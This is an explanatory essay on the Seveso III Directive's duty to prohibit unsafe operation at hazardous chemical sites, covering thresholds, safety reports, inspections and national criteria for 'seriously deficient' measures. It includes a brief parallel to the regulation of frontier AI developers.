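# The duty to prohibit unsafe operation under the Seveso III Directive, and what an equivalent for AI would need

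## How the Seveso III Directive controls hazardous sites

The Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is the EU's law on preventing major accidents at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as refineries, chemical works and fuel depots, and on limiting the harm when accidents happen. Because a directive binds member states rather than companies, each state has to write the rules into its own law and appoint one or more competent authorities to carry them out. Companies write their own safety documents, and the authorities examine these and inspect the sites. Under Article 19, the authorities must prohibit operation where a company's safety measures are "seriously deficient".

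### From the 1976 release to the 2012 text

The Directive is named after Seveso, a town north of Milan. On 10 July 1976, a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical plant in neighbouring Meda. The plant, which made the herbicide ingredient trichlorophenol, released a cloud containing the dioxin TCDD that drifted over Seveso. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, partly blames faster production and poor management of procedures. No immediate deaths were reported, but according to Wettig and Porter (1999), in *The Seveso II Directive*, the dioxin contaminated about ten square miles, more than 600 people had to leave their homes, and doctors treated as many as 2,000 for poisoning.

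Two years earlier, an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people. The two accidents prompted the first European law on the subject, Directive 82/501/EEC, adopted in 1982 after almost three years of negotiation. It applied to listed industrial activities in particular installations, so a company could avoid it by splitting its plant and stores into small enough units. Two amendments widened the law's coverage of storage after the disasters at Bhopal in 1984 and Basel in 1986, but this loophole remained until Directive 96/82/EC, or Seveso II, replaced the law in 1996. From then on, everything in the area under one company's control counted together.

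Seveso II also introduced two duties that concerned management more than equipment, a written prevention policy and a safety management system. Past accidents had prompted these additions. Wettig and Porter, one an official of the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other at the British safety regulator, report that management failings had played a significant part in over 90 per cent of accidents in the EU since 1982.

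Seveso III replaced Seveso II on 1 June 2015. Much of the revision was technical, because the EU had changed how it classifies chemicals. In an earlier report on how the law was working, the European Commission also listed among the changes stricter inspection standards and tighter provisions on public participation, land-use planning and access to justice.

### Which sites it covers

The Directive regulates establishments. An establishment is the whole area under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present at or above the Directive's thresholds. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls it. Annex I of the Directive sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for each named substance and each category of hazard. A site that reaches the first is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the second is upper-tier and has more duties. The thresholds are 10 and 25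 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 for anhydrous ammonia, and 2,500 and 25,000 for petrol and diesel. They apply to the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a tank that is usually half empty is counted at the most it is likely to hold.

A site can hold several substances and stay under every single threshold. In that case the operator adds up fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

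Each q is the quantity of a substance on the site, and each Q is that substance's threshold for the tier being tested. Suppose a site holds 150 tonnes of ammonia and 8 tonnes of chlorine, both toxic to inhale. Neither quantity reaches its upper-tier threshold (200 tonnes for ammonia, 25 for chlorine), but 150/200 + 8/25 = 1.07, so the site is upper-tier. The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a total of 1 or more for any of them puts the site in that tier.

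The Directive does not apply to military sites, radiation hazards, pipelines and transport outside the establishments it covers, offshore oil and gas, most mining, or most landfill.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists 11,059 Seveso establishments in the 27 member states in 2022. On average 43 per cent were upper-tier, or roughly 4,750 sites. Germany had 34 per cent of the total and France 11 per cent. The largest group was power generation, supply and distribution (15 per cent), followed by fuel storage (11 per cent) and wholesale and retail (9 per cent), so the typical Seveso site is not necessarily a chemical factory. The Commission reports growth of 168 sites since 2018, but its totals for the two years differ by 223.

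### A lower-tier ammonia store

Suppose a company wants to build a store for anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas, which it will keep as a liquid and sell to fertiliser makers. Its single tank will hold up to 150 tonnes. The store will be lower-tier, because the Directive's threshold for ammonia is 50 tonnes for lower-tier sites and 200 tonnes for upper-tier sites.

From the start, the operator has a general duty under Article 5 to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. It must also be able to prove to the authority, at any time, that it has done so. The burden of proof lies on the operator, as Wettig and Porter stressed about the 1996 law, so an inspector who doubts the store's relief valves does not have to show that they will fail.

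The first document the company must send the authority is a notification, a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. It identifies the company, the person in charge, the location of the store, the substance it will hold, the quantity and form of that substance, and the planned activity. It also describes the surroundings, including anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse, such as a fuel depot. Wettig and Porter read "reasonable" in the earlier law as long enough for the authority to study the notification and react, for instance by asking for more information or raising doubts. The company must also notify the authority before it significantly changes the quantity of ammonia or the process, or closes the store permanently.

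Next, the operator writes a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims and principles for preventing major accidents. The policy has to cover the role and responsibility of management and a commitment to keep improving. It should be proportionate to the hazard, so a single tank needs a shorter policy than a refinery. The operator reviews the policy at least every five years and sends it to the authority only where national law requires this, so in some countries the document may stay on the site.

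A policy needs an organisation to carry it out. The safety management system is that organisation, together with its procedures and monitoring. Annex III of the European Union's text lists what such a system must address, and most of it translates easily to the ammonia store:

- who is responsible for the tank, and what training staff and contractors receive;
- how the company identifies hazards in normal and abnormal operation, and judges their likelihood and severity;
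- operating and maintenance procedures, including checks for corrosion and ageing equipment;
- how the company plans changes, for example a new pump or a different unloading hose;
- preparation for emergencies;
- monitoring, including the reporting and investigation of near misses;
- periodic audit, and review by senior management.

A lower-tier operator may carry out its major-accident prevention policy by "other appropriate means, structures and management systems", as long as it takes the principles of Annex III into account. An upper-tier operator must implement the full safety management system.

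### The second tank

After a few years the company decides to add a second tank, which will bring the maximum to 260 tonnes and make the store upper-tier. Under Article 11 the operator must review its notification, policy and management system, and inform the authority of the updates, before making the change. The Directive treats a site that changes tier through its own modifications as a new establishment, so the additional upper-tier documents are also due before the tank comes into use.

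The most important of these is the safety report, which only upper-tier operators have to produce. The operator must show that it has identified its major-accident hazards and controls them, that its prevention policy and management system are in effect, that its equipment is designed, built, operated and maintained to be adequately safe and reliable, and that it has an internal emergency plan. The report must also give the authorities enough information to decide on new building around the site.

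Annex II sets the minimum contents of the safety report. For the ammonia store, the core would be a set of accident scenarios: a hose tears while a road tanker is unloading, a flood shifts a tank off its supports, a fire spreads from the fuel depot across the road. For each scenario, the operator gives the probability or the conditions under which it could happen, and the extent and severity of the consequences, with maps or equivalent descriptions of the area a toxic cloud would probably reach. The report describes the equipment that would limit a release, such as shut-off valves and water sprays. It reviews past accidents with the same substance and process, and refers explicitly to the measures the company has taken to prevent a repeat. It also names the organisations that helped write it, which may well include outside consultants.

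The operator must review the report at least every five years, and again after a major accident at the site. The authority can ask for a review at other times if new facts or new technical knowledge justify one.

Emergency planning under Article 12 also applies only to upper-tier sites. The operator writes an internal plan for action on the site, consulting its staff, and gives public authorities the information they need to write an external plan for the surrounding area. The authorities have two years after receiving that information to write the external plan, so the Directive allows a site to start operating before one exists. The authority can also decide, giving reasons, that a site needs no external plan, usually because an accident would not have effects beyond the site boundary.

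Both plans must be tested and reviewed at least every three years. The European Commission found that 96 per cent of upper-tier sites had an external plan or an exemption during 2019–2022, but in 2022, 21 per cent of the existing plans had not been tested within the previous three years. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic, and some cited a shortage of staff or money.

For every establishment, basic facts about the site and its substances, along with the date of the last site visit, must be permanently available to the public. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must also receive safety instructions without having to ask. Anyone may request the site's safety report, although the authority can withhold parts of it on grounds such as confidentiality.

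### What the authority does

The competent authority examines the safety report for the enlarged store and communicates its conclusions to the operator "within a reasonable period" of receiving it. The Directive does not specify a number of days. The authority does the same for each updated report it receives.

A safety report is the operator's own account of its site and may be mistaken or slanted, so the authority checks it by inspection. Under Article 20, inspectors examine the technical, organisational and managerial systems in use in a planned and systematic way, and they check whether the safety report adequately reflects conditions at the site. They can inspect before receiving a report, and they also inspect lower-tier sites, which have no safety report.

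By default, inspectors must visit upper-tier establishments at least once a year and lower-tier ones at least once every three years. An authority can depart from these intervals if it draws up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards, which must consider at least each site's possible impact on people and the environment and its record of compliance. Inspectors might then visit a well-run store in open country less often than a badly run one beside a school. The authority must also carry out a non-routine inspection as soon as possible after serious complaints, accidents, near misses and breaches.

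The authority must send the operator its conclusions and a list of necessary actions within four months of each inspection, and it must ensure that the operator takes those actions within a reasonable period. If the inspectors found an important case of non-compliance, they must inspect the site again within six months.

Many authorities appear to use the exception, according to European Commission figures. In 2019–2022 authorities inspected an average of 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. The Commission reports that the other 35 per cent came under programmes based on a systematic appraisal, so they were not necessarily breaches. Authorities inspected 86 per cent of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65 per cent. These percentages are approximate because some member states counted the same sites under both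 kinds of programme.

### No licence in the text

The ammonia store does not need the authority's permission to operate at any point in this sequence. None of the Directive's 34 articles requires an operator to obtain a licence or expressly forbids it to start before the authority has approved its safety report. The operator has to notify the authority, draw up, send and review a safety report, and prove that it has taken the necessary measures. The authority has to examine the report, communicate its conclusions, inspect the site and, in serious cases, prohibit operation.

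Article 10(6) is the provision that comes closest to requiring approval before a site opens. For a new upper-tier site, the authority must communicate its conclusions on the safety report before construction or operation begins, and where appropriate it prohibits the start. Wettig and Porter discussed the corresponding step in the 1996 law. They accepted that the law did not explicitly mention a permit, but thought it clear that the authority had to take an "active decision" to allow or prohibit use, and that merely confirming that the report had arrived and seemed complete would not be enough. This is a sensible reading, but they offered it as a personal opinion, and the 2012 text still provides only for prohibition, not for approval. Lower-tier sites receive even less scrutiny in advance. They have no safety report to examine, and the first outsider to check the prevention policy against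 conditions on site may be an inspector who visits some time after dangerous substances have arrived.

The Directive sets minimum duties for industry, and member states may impose stricter ones, such as requiring an operating permit. National law therefore determines whether the company needs permission to fill its tanks. Member states also make the planning decisions on where such sites may be located.

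Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are in a partly similar position. Some have written safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do when thresholds are reached. As at chemical sites, the company that creates the hazard writes the account of how it is controlled, and in most places an AI developer does not need a licence. An authority that found the developer's measures badly inadequate would therefore need some other legal power to stop the model. Article 19 gives authorities such a power over chemical sites.

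## What Article 19 obliges and allows authorities to prohibit

Article 19's four sentences contain a duty to prohibit, an option to prohibit, a rule about inspection findings and a right of appeal for the operator. The European Union carried over three of the sentences word for word from its 1996 directive. The hardest question is how much choice the duty leaves to the authority.

### The duty and the option

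Member states "shall" prohibit the use of a site where the operator's measures for preventing major accidents and limiting their effects are "seriously deficient". This duty applies even if no accident has happened and no danger is imminent. It also applies whatever the reason for the deficiency, including when the operator cannot afford repairs. Since inspections also cover management, "measures" presumably includes training and procedures as well as equipment.

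Article 19 places the duty on the member state, whose national law must pass it on to the competent authority. A national law that allowed the authority to stop seriously deficient sites, but did not require it to, would seem to fall short of the article's first sentence.

Member states "may" prohibit use, but do not have to, if the operator has not submitted the notification, reports or other required information within the specified period. An authority can send a reminder instead, even when the document is years late.

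That period is sometimes vague. Existing upper-tier sites had until 1 June 2016 to send a safety report under the new rules, but a new site has to send one "a reasonable period of time" before construction or operation starts, so whether its report is late can be disputed until the site opens. The option also covers only documents that the operator must send to the authority. In countries where lower-tier operators do not have to send in their prevention policy, an operator that never wrote one has not missed a submission, so the authority would have to rely on the duty to prohibit instead. It would also have to rely on the duty if a safety report arrived on time but was full of errors.

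### What an order can cover

An order can apply to a whole establishment, an installation, a storage facility or any part of one. The European Union defines an installation as a technical unit in which a company produces, uses, handles or stores dangerous substances, including its pipework, private railway sidings and unloading quays. An authority could therefore stop rail deliveries to an ammonia store and leave the rest of the site running.

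Some authorities prohibit only part of an establishment from operating. Domján (2021), in *Survey on Enforcement*, collected answers about Article 19 from 20 respondents in 19 countries for Hungary's disaster-management directorate. The German respondent reported that an order often covers only critical installations or single processes, and Lithuania's figures referred to particular pieces of hazardous equipment.

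The order can stop use or prevent "bringing into use", so an authority can act before a new tank receives its first delivery. Stopping the use of a full tank is more complicated than switching off a reactor, because the Directive defines storage as the presence of a substance for warehousing, safe custody or keeping in stock. A full tank is therefore arguably in use even when every valve is shut, and the operator may have to empty it to comply, which is itself hazardous. Article 19 has no rules on this. It also sets no deadline for making an order, no condition for lifting one, and no rule on whether the site stays shut during an appeal. National law determines which body hears the appeal, and it need not be a court.

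### What changed in 2012

The only new sentence in Article 19 requires member states, when deciding whether to prohibit operation, to take into account, among other things, "serious failures to take the necessary actions identified in the inspection report".

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) still had the 1996 wording, so the new sentence was added while the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were working on the text. The European Parliament (2011) wanted stronger rules on prevention, and its environment committee thought that 30 major accidents a year were too many and that the revision should strengthen important provisions. The new sentence fits that aim, although this does not prove that the committee wrote it.

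The Commission's draft already obliged authorities to give the operator a list of necessary actions after a visit and to ensure that the operator took them. This was stricter than the 1996 directive, under which the authority prepared a report and followed it up with the management "where necessary". The new sentence links failure to take those actions to prohibition, which the draft did not do.

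The requirement to consider ignored instructions probably helps the authority most in a dispute. The authority can prove that an operator ignored an instruction with a letter and a second site visit, whereas proving that a cooling system is inadequate may take expert evidence. The authority only has to consider serious cases, and even these do not automatically lead to a prohibition. Ignored instructions are one factor among others, so the authority can also find a site seriously deficient on the first visit.

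### The link to the safety report

Article 10(6) connects prohibition to the examination of the safety report, and the change in its wording is harder to interpret. The European Union's 1996 directive required the authority either to communicate its conclusions to the operator or to prohibit use. The Commission's draft listed the same two steps without "and" or "or" between them. Under the final text, the authority always communicates its conclusions "and, where appropriate, in accordance with Article 19", prohibits the start or continued use of the establishment.

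Given the reference to Article 19, "where appropriate" more plausibly means "where Article 19 applies" than that the authority may choose whether to prohibit. Article 19 already requires a prohibition if the report reveals seriously deficient measures, and a general phrase in a procedural paragraph is a weak basis for removing that requirement. Because "and" has replaced "or", an operator is now entitled to the authority's conclusions on the report even if the authority closes the site, which should make an appeal easier to prepare.

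The paragraph also covers updated reports, so reading one can lead an authority to prohibit operation at a site that has been running for decades.

### Prohibition orders and other measures

In the memorandum attached to its 2010 draft, the European Commission described the articles on non-compliance as covering "prohibitions of use and other penalties". This wording is loose because it classes a prohibition as a penalty. An operator who pays a fine can go on using a leaking tank, whereas a prohibition order takes the tank out of use, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

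Authorities also have other ways to intervene, some of them under national law:

| Measure | Purpose | Trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition order (Article 19) | To keep all or part of a site out of use | Seriously deficient measures, or missing documents | A successful appeal, or a decision to lift it under national law |
| Corrective order (national powers used to carry out Article 20(7)) | To put a fault right while operation continues | An inspection identifies necessary actions | The operator completes the actions |
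| Penalty (Article 28) | To punish and deter | A breach of the national rules that implement the Directive | Payment of the fine or completion of the sentence, even if the fault remains |
| Withdrawal of an operating permit | To end the legal permission to run the site | Grounds in national permit law | A new or restored permit |
| Emergency shutdown | To contain an event or stop it from getting worse | A leak, a fire or another loss of control | A decision that restarting is safe |

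The article on penalties, new in 2012, lets member states decide the amounts and who can be penalised, as long as the penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Individuals can be penalised as well as companies. The Dutch respondent to Domján's survey reported that a court had recently fined a company, its director and its safety manager for not taking enough measures.

One incident can lead to several of these measures. At a Hungarian fertiliser plant, inspectors noticed a smell and found dead birds, and traced both to toxic hydrogen sulphide leaking from a process tank. The authority dealt with the leak by having the process safely shut down on the spot. It then prohibited use of the equipment until the operator had corrected the fault, which meant the company could no longer decide for itself when to restart.

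Without an order, the company decides when to restart a process after an accident. The Finnish respondent reported that companies quite often keep the process closed until they know it is safe enough, or have nothing left to restart, so the authority does not need to prohibit anything. Article 17 of the Directive requires the authority to ensure that any urgent measures needed after a major accident are taken and that the operator takes remedial measures, but it does not mention prohibition. Article 19 still applies after an accident if the remaining safety measures are seriously deficient.

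Suspending a permit can have the same effect as a prohibition order. In a Belgian case, the authorities suspended a company's permit and restored it only after Seveso inspectors had verified the repairs.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company fills cylinders with chlorine and keeps up to 30 tonnes on site, enough to make the site upper-tier. Its tanks, valves and alarms are in excellent condition, and the staff know what to do in a leak. But the site opened two years ago, and the company has never sent the authority a safety report.

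The option to prohibit clearly applies, so the authority may stop the site or give the operator another month. It is less clear whether the duty to prohibit also applies. One could argue that it does, because the burden of proof lies on the operator. An operator with no report has not proved that its measures are adequate, so on this argument the authority has to treat them as seriously deficient.

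This argument goes too far, because if a missing report always amounted to serious deficiency, the duty to prohibit would cover every such case and authorities would not need a separate option to prohibit over missing reports. It makes more sense to treat a missing report as a reason to inspect. If inspectors find that the company never analysed its hazards, the measures themselves could be seriously deficient. If they find a thorough analysis that the company failed to send, the authority may still prohibit operation but doesn't have to.

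Authorities disagree on how to use that option. A Belgian respondent to the survey thought it would be very difficult to prohibit use over procedural deficiencies alone, and wanted "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem". But in one case, inspectors stopped a petrochemical operator from handling dangerous substances because its safety report had not yet been approved. The operator resumed after getting the approval. Romania's criteria list a missing safety report as a ground for prohibition.

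Suppose a second company stores 220 tonnes of ammonia. It submitted a complete safety report on time. The report describes ten gas detectors that close the shut-off valves when ammonia escapes. An inspector tests the detectors and finds that seven do not work.

No document is missing, so the authority cannot use its discretionary power to prohibit use on that ground. It has to decide whether the company's measures are seriously deficient. If they are, it must prohibit use, although perhaps only of the unloading bay that the detectors protect. Otherwise, it can issue a corrective order and let the site keep running. It cannot lawfully conclude that the measures are seriously deficient and then set a deadline instead of prohibiting use, because the first sentence of Article 19 makes no exception for operators who promise repairs.

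The answer depends on facts that Article 19 does not list, such as how quickly staff could close the valves by hand. National criteria vary in how much they help. Suppose the inspection takes place on 1 March and the authority chooses a corrective order. It must send the company its conclusions and the necessary actions by 1 July. If it regards the broken detectors as an important case of non-compliance, it must also inspect again by 1 September. If the seven detectors are still broken then, the authority must take that failure into account, and another deadline would be hard to justify.

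The authority can easily prove that it has grounds to stop the chlorine site, even though the equipment there is sound. To stop the ammonia site, where people could be hurt, it has to argue about what "seriously" means.

### Can an authority avoid the duty?

A sceptic could argue that the duty is much weaker than the word "shall" suggests, because it arises only when measures are seriously deficient, and the authority judges whether they are. An authority that wants the ammonia site to stay open can therefore describe the problem with the detectors as an ordinary fault and issue a corrective order, so that the duty never arises.

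The argument is weakest on who judges whether measures are seriously deficient. Article 19 applies where they "are" seriously deficient, whether or not the authority thinks so. The Directive explicitly leaves some other matters to the authority, which "may decide" under Article 12(8), for instance, that a site needs no external emergency plan. An authority that knows about the seven detectors and makes no finding may therefore already be in breach. In practice its judgement will still carry a lot of weight, because the Directive does not define "seriously deficient" and judges lack expertise in chemical engineering. The Dutch respondent to Domján's survey wrote that courts find Seveso very difficult to understand.

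Article 19 guarantees the operator an appeal against a prohibition order, but it gives nobody an appeal against a decision not to make one. This gives a cautious authority a reason to set deadlines rather than prohibit operation, since a company is much more likely to sue over a closure. The German respondent's authority would not rely on "soft skill deficiencies" such as a lack of competence, which are hard to demonstrate in court. It mostly uses technical deficiencies, with help from external experts. The operator formally has to prove that its measures are adequate, but once a dispute reaches court, the authority seems to do much of the proving.

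Neighbours have the strongest reason to challenge an authority's failure to act. Article 23 of the Directive lets them seek a review if the authority mishandles a request for information, and also lets them challenge decisions on new sites, significant modifications and new developments nearby. It does not cover a failure to prohibit the use of an existing site. The Commission's wider draft expressly allowed challenges to "decisions, acts or omissions" and included external emergency plans, but it did not cover prohibition either. Neighbours who want a court to order a closure must therefore find a right to sue in national law or persuade the court that they can rely on Article 19 directly.

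They can, however, make a problem hard to overlook. A serious complaint obliges the authority to inspect, and anyone may then ask for the conclusions, which the authority has to release unless a ground for confidentiality applies. A neighbour of the ammonia site could obtain a written record that the detectors were broken and that the company had to repair them. If the company did nothing, the sentence added in 2012 would require the authority to take that into account, and the authority could not easily explain why it had still made no finding.

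The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry out a directive. This remedy is better suited to a national law that turns "shall" into "may", or to lax practice across many sites, than to one missed finding at one site. Member states must report major accidents to the Commission and report every four years on how they have implemented the Directive. The Directive does not expressly require them to list the sites where they considered a prohibition and decided against it, so the Commission would probably need a complaint or an accident to learn of such a decision.

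Some inspectors appear to treat prohibition as a last resort. The Belgian respondent wrote that the authorities had so far considered prosecution or prohibition only where stricter inspection strategies, such as frequent visits or formal declarations from top managers, had not worked well enough, and called the decision "more strategy-driven than deficiency-driven". This is only one official's account. The approach may be sensible for a company that keeps making minor mistakes, but if a company's measures were seriously deficient while the authority was trying those strategies, the authority had a duty to stop the dangerous part of the site straight away.

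## When safety measures count as seriously deficient

Few national authorities seem to have defined "seriously deficient" in writing. The main evidence is the survey by Domján, who presented the results to an EU working group of Seveso inspectors on 1 October 2021.

### What Hungary asked

The Hungarian directorate ran the survey because it wanted its prohibition orders to survive appeal. It hoped to set transparent criteria, and asked whether other countries had a good practice it could copy, such as a detailed legal checklist of operators' key obligations.

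The 19 countries that took part were 18 EU members and Norway, which also has obligations under the Directive. Thirteen of the 20 respondents answered for all the Seveso authorities in their country, and most of the others answered only for their own authority or region. France, which has many Seveso sites, does not appear in the results.

The survey results are slides with charts and respondents' comments. They rely on officials' accounts of their own practice. The answers on criteria add up to 19 rather than 20. An official probably knows whether the authority has a written test, so the survey is fairly good evidence on that point. It is weaker evidence of how authorities decide, because a comment may be one inspector's opinion and the slides do not compare the answers with actual orders.

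Fifteen respondents said that their authorities had no specific criteria and decided case by case. Only Romania reported criteria in legislation, and only Norway reported them in a guidance document. Finland's and Slovakia's answers fitted none of these categories.

Finland has criteria for the improvements that inspectors demand after a visit. The authority usually sets a deadline, and if the company does not react in time, the authority first imposes fines and then prohibits operation. The Italian respondent similarly said that the law usually provides for a request to comply before any prohibition. Under both systems, a fault leads to prohibition mainly because the company has not fixed it. This is reasonable for an overdue audit, but some faults are serious on the day inspectors find them, and Article 19 then obliges the authority to prohibit use without waiting for a deadline.

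The Slovak respondent gave two conditions: an imminent threat to life, health, the environment or property, and an operator that has not remedied serious violations or deficiencies. The test is broad if either condition is enough, but if the authority needs both, it is narrower than Article 19, which requires neither imminent danger nor an earlier warning.

### Romania's list

Romania first considered defining serious deficiencies in its Seveso law, Parlamentul României's *Lege privind controlul asupra pericolelor de accident major* (2015). A draft limited them to deficiencies that inspectors find on site, that have no alternative solution and that can cause immediate major accidents. A missing safety report would rarely have met this definition, and a badly trained night shift might not have either, since the company could call in other staff. The definition would have excluded much of what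 Article 19 covers.

The adopted Romanian law, Parlamentul României's *Lege nr. 59 din 11 aprilie 2016* (2016), does not contain the definition. It repeats the Directive's rules on when authorities must and may prohibit operation, and leaves the procedure to a joint order of the environment and interior ministers. The ministers had one year to issue the order, but Order 784/91/2021, which approves the procedure, dates from 8 July 2021, more than four years after the deadline.

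The presentation *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* sets out the criteria in three groups: organisational, technical and location. The location criteria concern the distance between a site and its neighbours.

The organisational group has six criteria. A company can meet the criteria for prohibition if it fails to submit the notification, prevention policy, safety report, internal emergency plan or other required information on time, or if it fails to carry out a risk analysis following the guides and methods the authorities have developed or use. It can also do so if its documents leave out minimum information about its safety management system, or if it has neither its own emergency response service nor a contract with a private one.

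The technical criteria include a lack of fire protection or safety systems, a lack of measuring and control equipment, and failure to provide an alarm for people living in the risk areas the operator has identified. They also include failure to carry out technical measures that the operator's safety report or prevention policy identified for safe operation. This last criterion should be easy to apply, because the inspector only has to compare the document with the plant. However, an operator can make it easier to meet by listing fewer measures, so the criterion depends on the authority having examined the report properly beforehand.

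In Romania, safety equipment that does not work as designed is a ground for prohibition unless the operator shows that the fault is temporary and provides adequate compensating measures. For example, if the pump that feeds a water curtain around a tank breaks down, the operator could hire a mobile pump and show the inspector a delivery date for the new one. Without this exception, a company could face closure over any breakdown, even one it was handling well. The operator must also produce the evidence, which is consistent with the burden of proof in Article 5 of the Directive.

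The sensible reading is that an operator must meet both conditions to avoid a prohibition, although the English wording, read literally, requires only one. A temporary fault with nothing in place of the equipment leaves people unprotected until the repair, and a compensating measure with no end date may become the normal way of running the plant.

Most of the criteria name a kind of failure without saying how extensive it must be to count as serious. For example, the list doesn't specify how many pressure gauges a site must lack, so Romanian officials still have to use judgement. The presentation adds that they should apply prohibition with regard to safety and "without unjustified impairment of the economic activity of the operator". Under this principle, an authority might close one storage tank instead of the whole site. But it must still prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously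 deficient, because Romanian law, like the Directive, makes prohibition mandatory in that case.

### Norway's shared procedure

In Norway, several authorities supervise major-accident sites, and they share an unpublished procedure for cases in which one of them finds obviously inadequate safety measures. The procedure is meant to give them a consistent understanding of the situation, lead to appropriate follow-up, and help them carry out a prohibition when one is necessary. According to DSB, the civil protection directorate that coordinates the authorities, a coordination group has to make sure that they treat companies alike. The group also writes inspection guidelines and trains inspectors.

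The slides by Domján give the procedure's headings for inadequate measures:

- serious system deviations;
- extensive organisational or technical changes that the authorities consider to affect safety;
- organisational or technical deficiencies in operation that the company has not dealt with by the deadline after an inspection;
- serious incidents;
- messages of concern that the authorities consider serious, an item to which the slide adds a question mark.

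These headings are much broader than Romania's criteria, and some work better as reasons to investigate than as findings of serious deficiency. A company with sound measures can still have a serious incident, and an employee's concern may be mistaken. The heading on missed deadlines is the easiest to apply, and it closely matches the sentence about ignored instructions that the EU added to Article 19 in 2012.

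Because the Norwegian procedure is confidential, operators cannot check their own sites against it, and neighbours cannot tell whether the authorities followed it. In England, the Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards (COMAH) offences* similarly mentions established enforcement procedures that only authorised officers and team leaders can open. The argument that confidentiality stops companies from aiming for the bare minimum is a poor one when falling below that minimum means closure, since the authority presumably wants companies to stay well clear of it.

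### What an authority can prove

Officials disagree about whether organisational failings can justify a prohibition. The German respondent's authority avoids "soft skill" grounds because they are hard to prove in court. The Italian respondent to Domján's survey described a similar difficulty in criminal cases, where judges and lawyers struggle with questions about whether a company has put its safety management system into practice. Prosecutors are therefore wary of arguments without clear boundaries and usually prefer to let the Seveso authority check whether the operator has taken adequate measures.

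A technical fault is easier to prove than a shift supervisor's incompetence. An outside expert can test a relief valve by measuring the pressure at which it opens and comparing that with the design, but no comparable test exists for a supervisor's competence.

Management failings cause most major accidents, as a recital of *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) states. An authority that acts only on technical faults will often have to wait until bad management has led to broken equipment, and by then the fault may already have caused an accident.

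Romania's list includes a group of organisational criteria but, like the German approach, avoids soft skills. Four of the six criteria concern missing or incomplete documents, one concerns the risk analysis, and one concerns the lack of an emergency response service. An official can prove nearly all of these failings from a file. None of the criteria directly covers tired operators, poor training or a manager who tells staff to ignore an alarm. A company that describes an excellent management system but never follows it may therefore not meet any criterion for prohibition, at least until its equipment fails, although leaving the system out of its documents would meet one.

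The survey results also include 22 suggested criteria, some of which relate more closely to how a site operates, such as too few trained staff, systematic failure to monitor and maintain equipment, and systematic failure to follow process-control procedures. An authority could prove these largely by counting, for example by comparing training certificates with the shift rota or adding up the overdue tests in the maintenance log. These criteria would not cover everything the German respondent had in mind, but they would allow an authority to act on bad management before a tank leaks.

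The Belgian respondent also could not imagine an authority prohibiting use over one specific deficiency, and saw prohibition as a measure for "very poor performers", companies that typically have many technical and managerial problems. This may be how Belgian inspectors behave, but it is a weak reading of Article 19, which applies to any part of an installation. If the only shut-off valve on a chlorine tank has seized, that one fault can leave the tank unprotected, and the authority can prohibit use of the tank without closing the company.

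The Directive allows authorities to prohibit operation over missing documents, so the same respondent's doubt about purely procedural faults is about whether an authority would dare to act on them. Romania's criterion on missing documents restates that option. The other organisational criteria go further, because they also cover a safety report that arrives on time but lacks a proper risk analysis. Closing a site on that ground would be hard to justify if the company had analysed its hazards well but used a different method from the one in the official guide.

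### A list or an inspector's judgement

Where the decision depends on inspection strategy, as the Belgian respondent described, a company's record matters a great deal, so authorities could treat two companies with the same faulty valve differently. Some of this difference is legitimate, because Article 19 requires authorities to consider serious failures to act on earlier inspections. But without written criteria, neither company can tell how close it is to a prohibition, and inspectors in neighbouring regions may apply different thresholds. According to another recital of *Council Directive 96/82/EC*, differences in inspection arrangements may lead to different levels of protection. Differences in the test for prohibition probably have the same effect.

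Written criteria should also help authorities defend their decisions on appeal, which is why Hungary was interested in them. In Bulgaria, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled most of a modified permit, partly because it was unclear which criteria the authority had used. With a published list, an authority can name the criterion it applied and then prove that the facts meet it.

This benefit has limits. A Hungarian court annulled an order closing an ageing plant because it found the proof insufficient, and a criterion on ageing would not have supplied the missing proof. The survey results also do not show whether Romanian prohibitions fare better in court, because Romania's order was less than three months old when Domján presented them.

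The best argument against a fixed list is that sites can be dangerous in ways its drafters did not foresee. A plant might have a slow alarm, a shut-off valve that is a long walk away, and one operator doing the work of two at weekends. Each of these faults might fall outside the Romanian criteria, yet together they could turn a small leak into a major accident. If a court treats the list as complete, the operator can argue that its measures are not seriously deficient. A list can also fall behind technical progress. Romania judges fire protection and safety systems by the technical regulations that applied when the company commissioned or modernised the installation, so an old plant can pass these two criteria with outdated equipment.

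Box-ticking is a related risk, because several of Romania's organisational criteria concern the minimum contents of documents, and a consultant can supply those contents without anything changing on the site.

More general criteria do not solve the problem. One of the 22 suggestions in the survey is a lack of overfill protection on a primary storage tank, which an inspector can see. The criterion "absence of necessary safety measures" restates the question, because the dispute will be about which measures are necessary.

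Ireland's approach to safety reports is somewhere in between. The Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) divides the examination into several elements, including the management system, the prediction of accidents and emergency response, and gives criteria for each. A report that meets the criteria is acceptable. If it does not, the unmet criteria help the inspector decide whether to ask for more information or reject the report as "so seriously deficient" that the company has to write a new one. However, the criteria apply only to the report, and a site with a very poor report may have excellent safety equipment. Ireland took part in the Hungarian survey and seems to have been among the countries without specific criteria for prohibition, so an authority can have detailed criteria for assessing reports without having any for prohibiting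 a site's operation.

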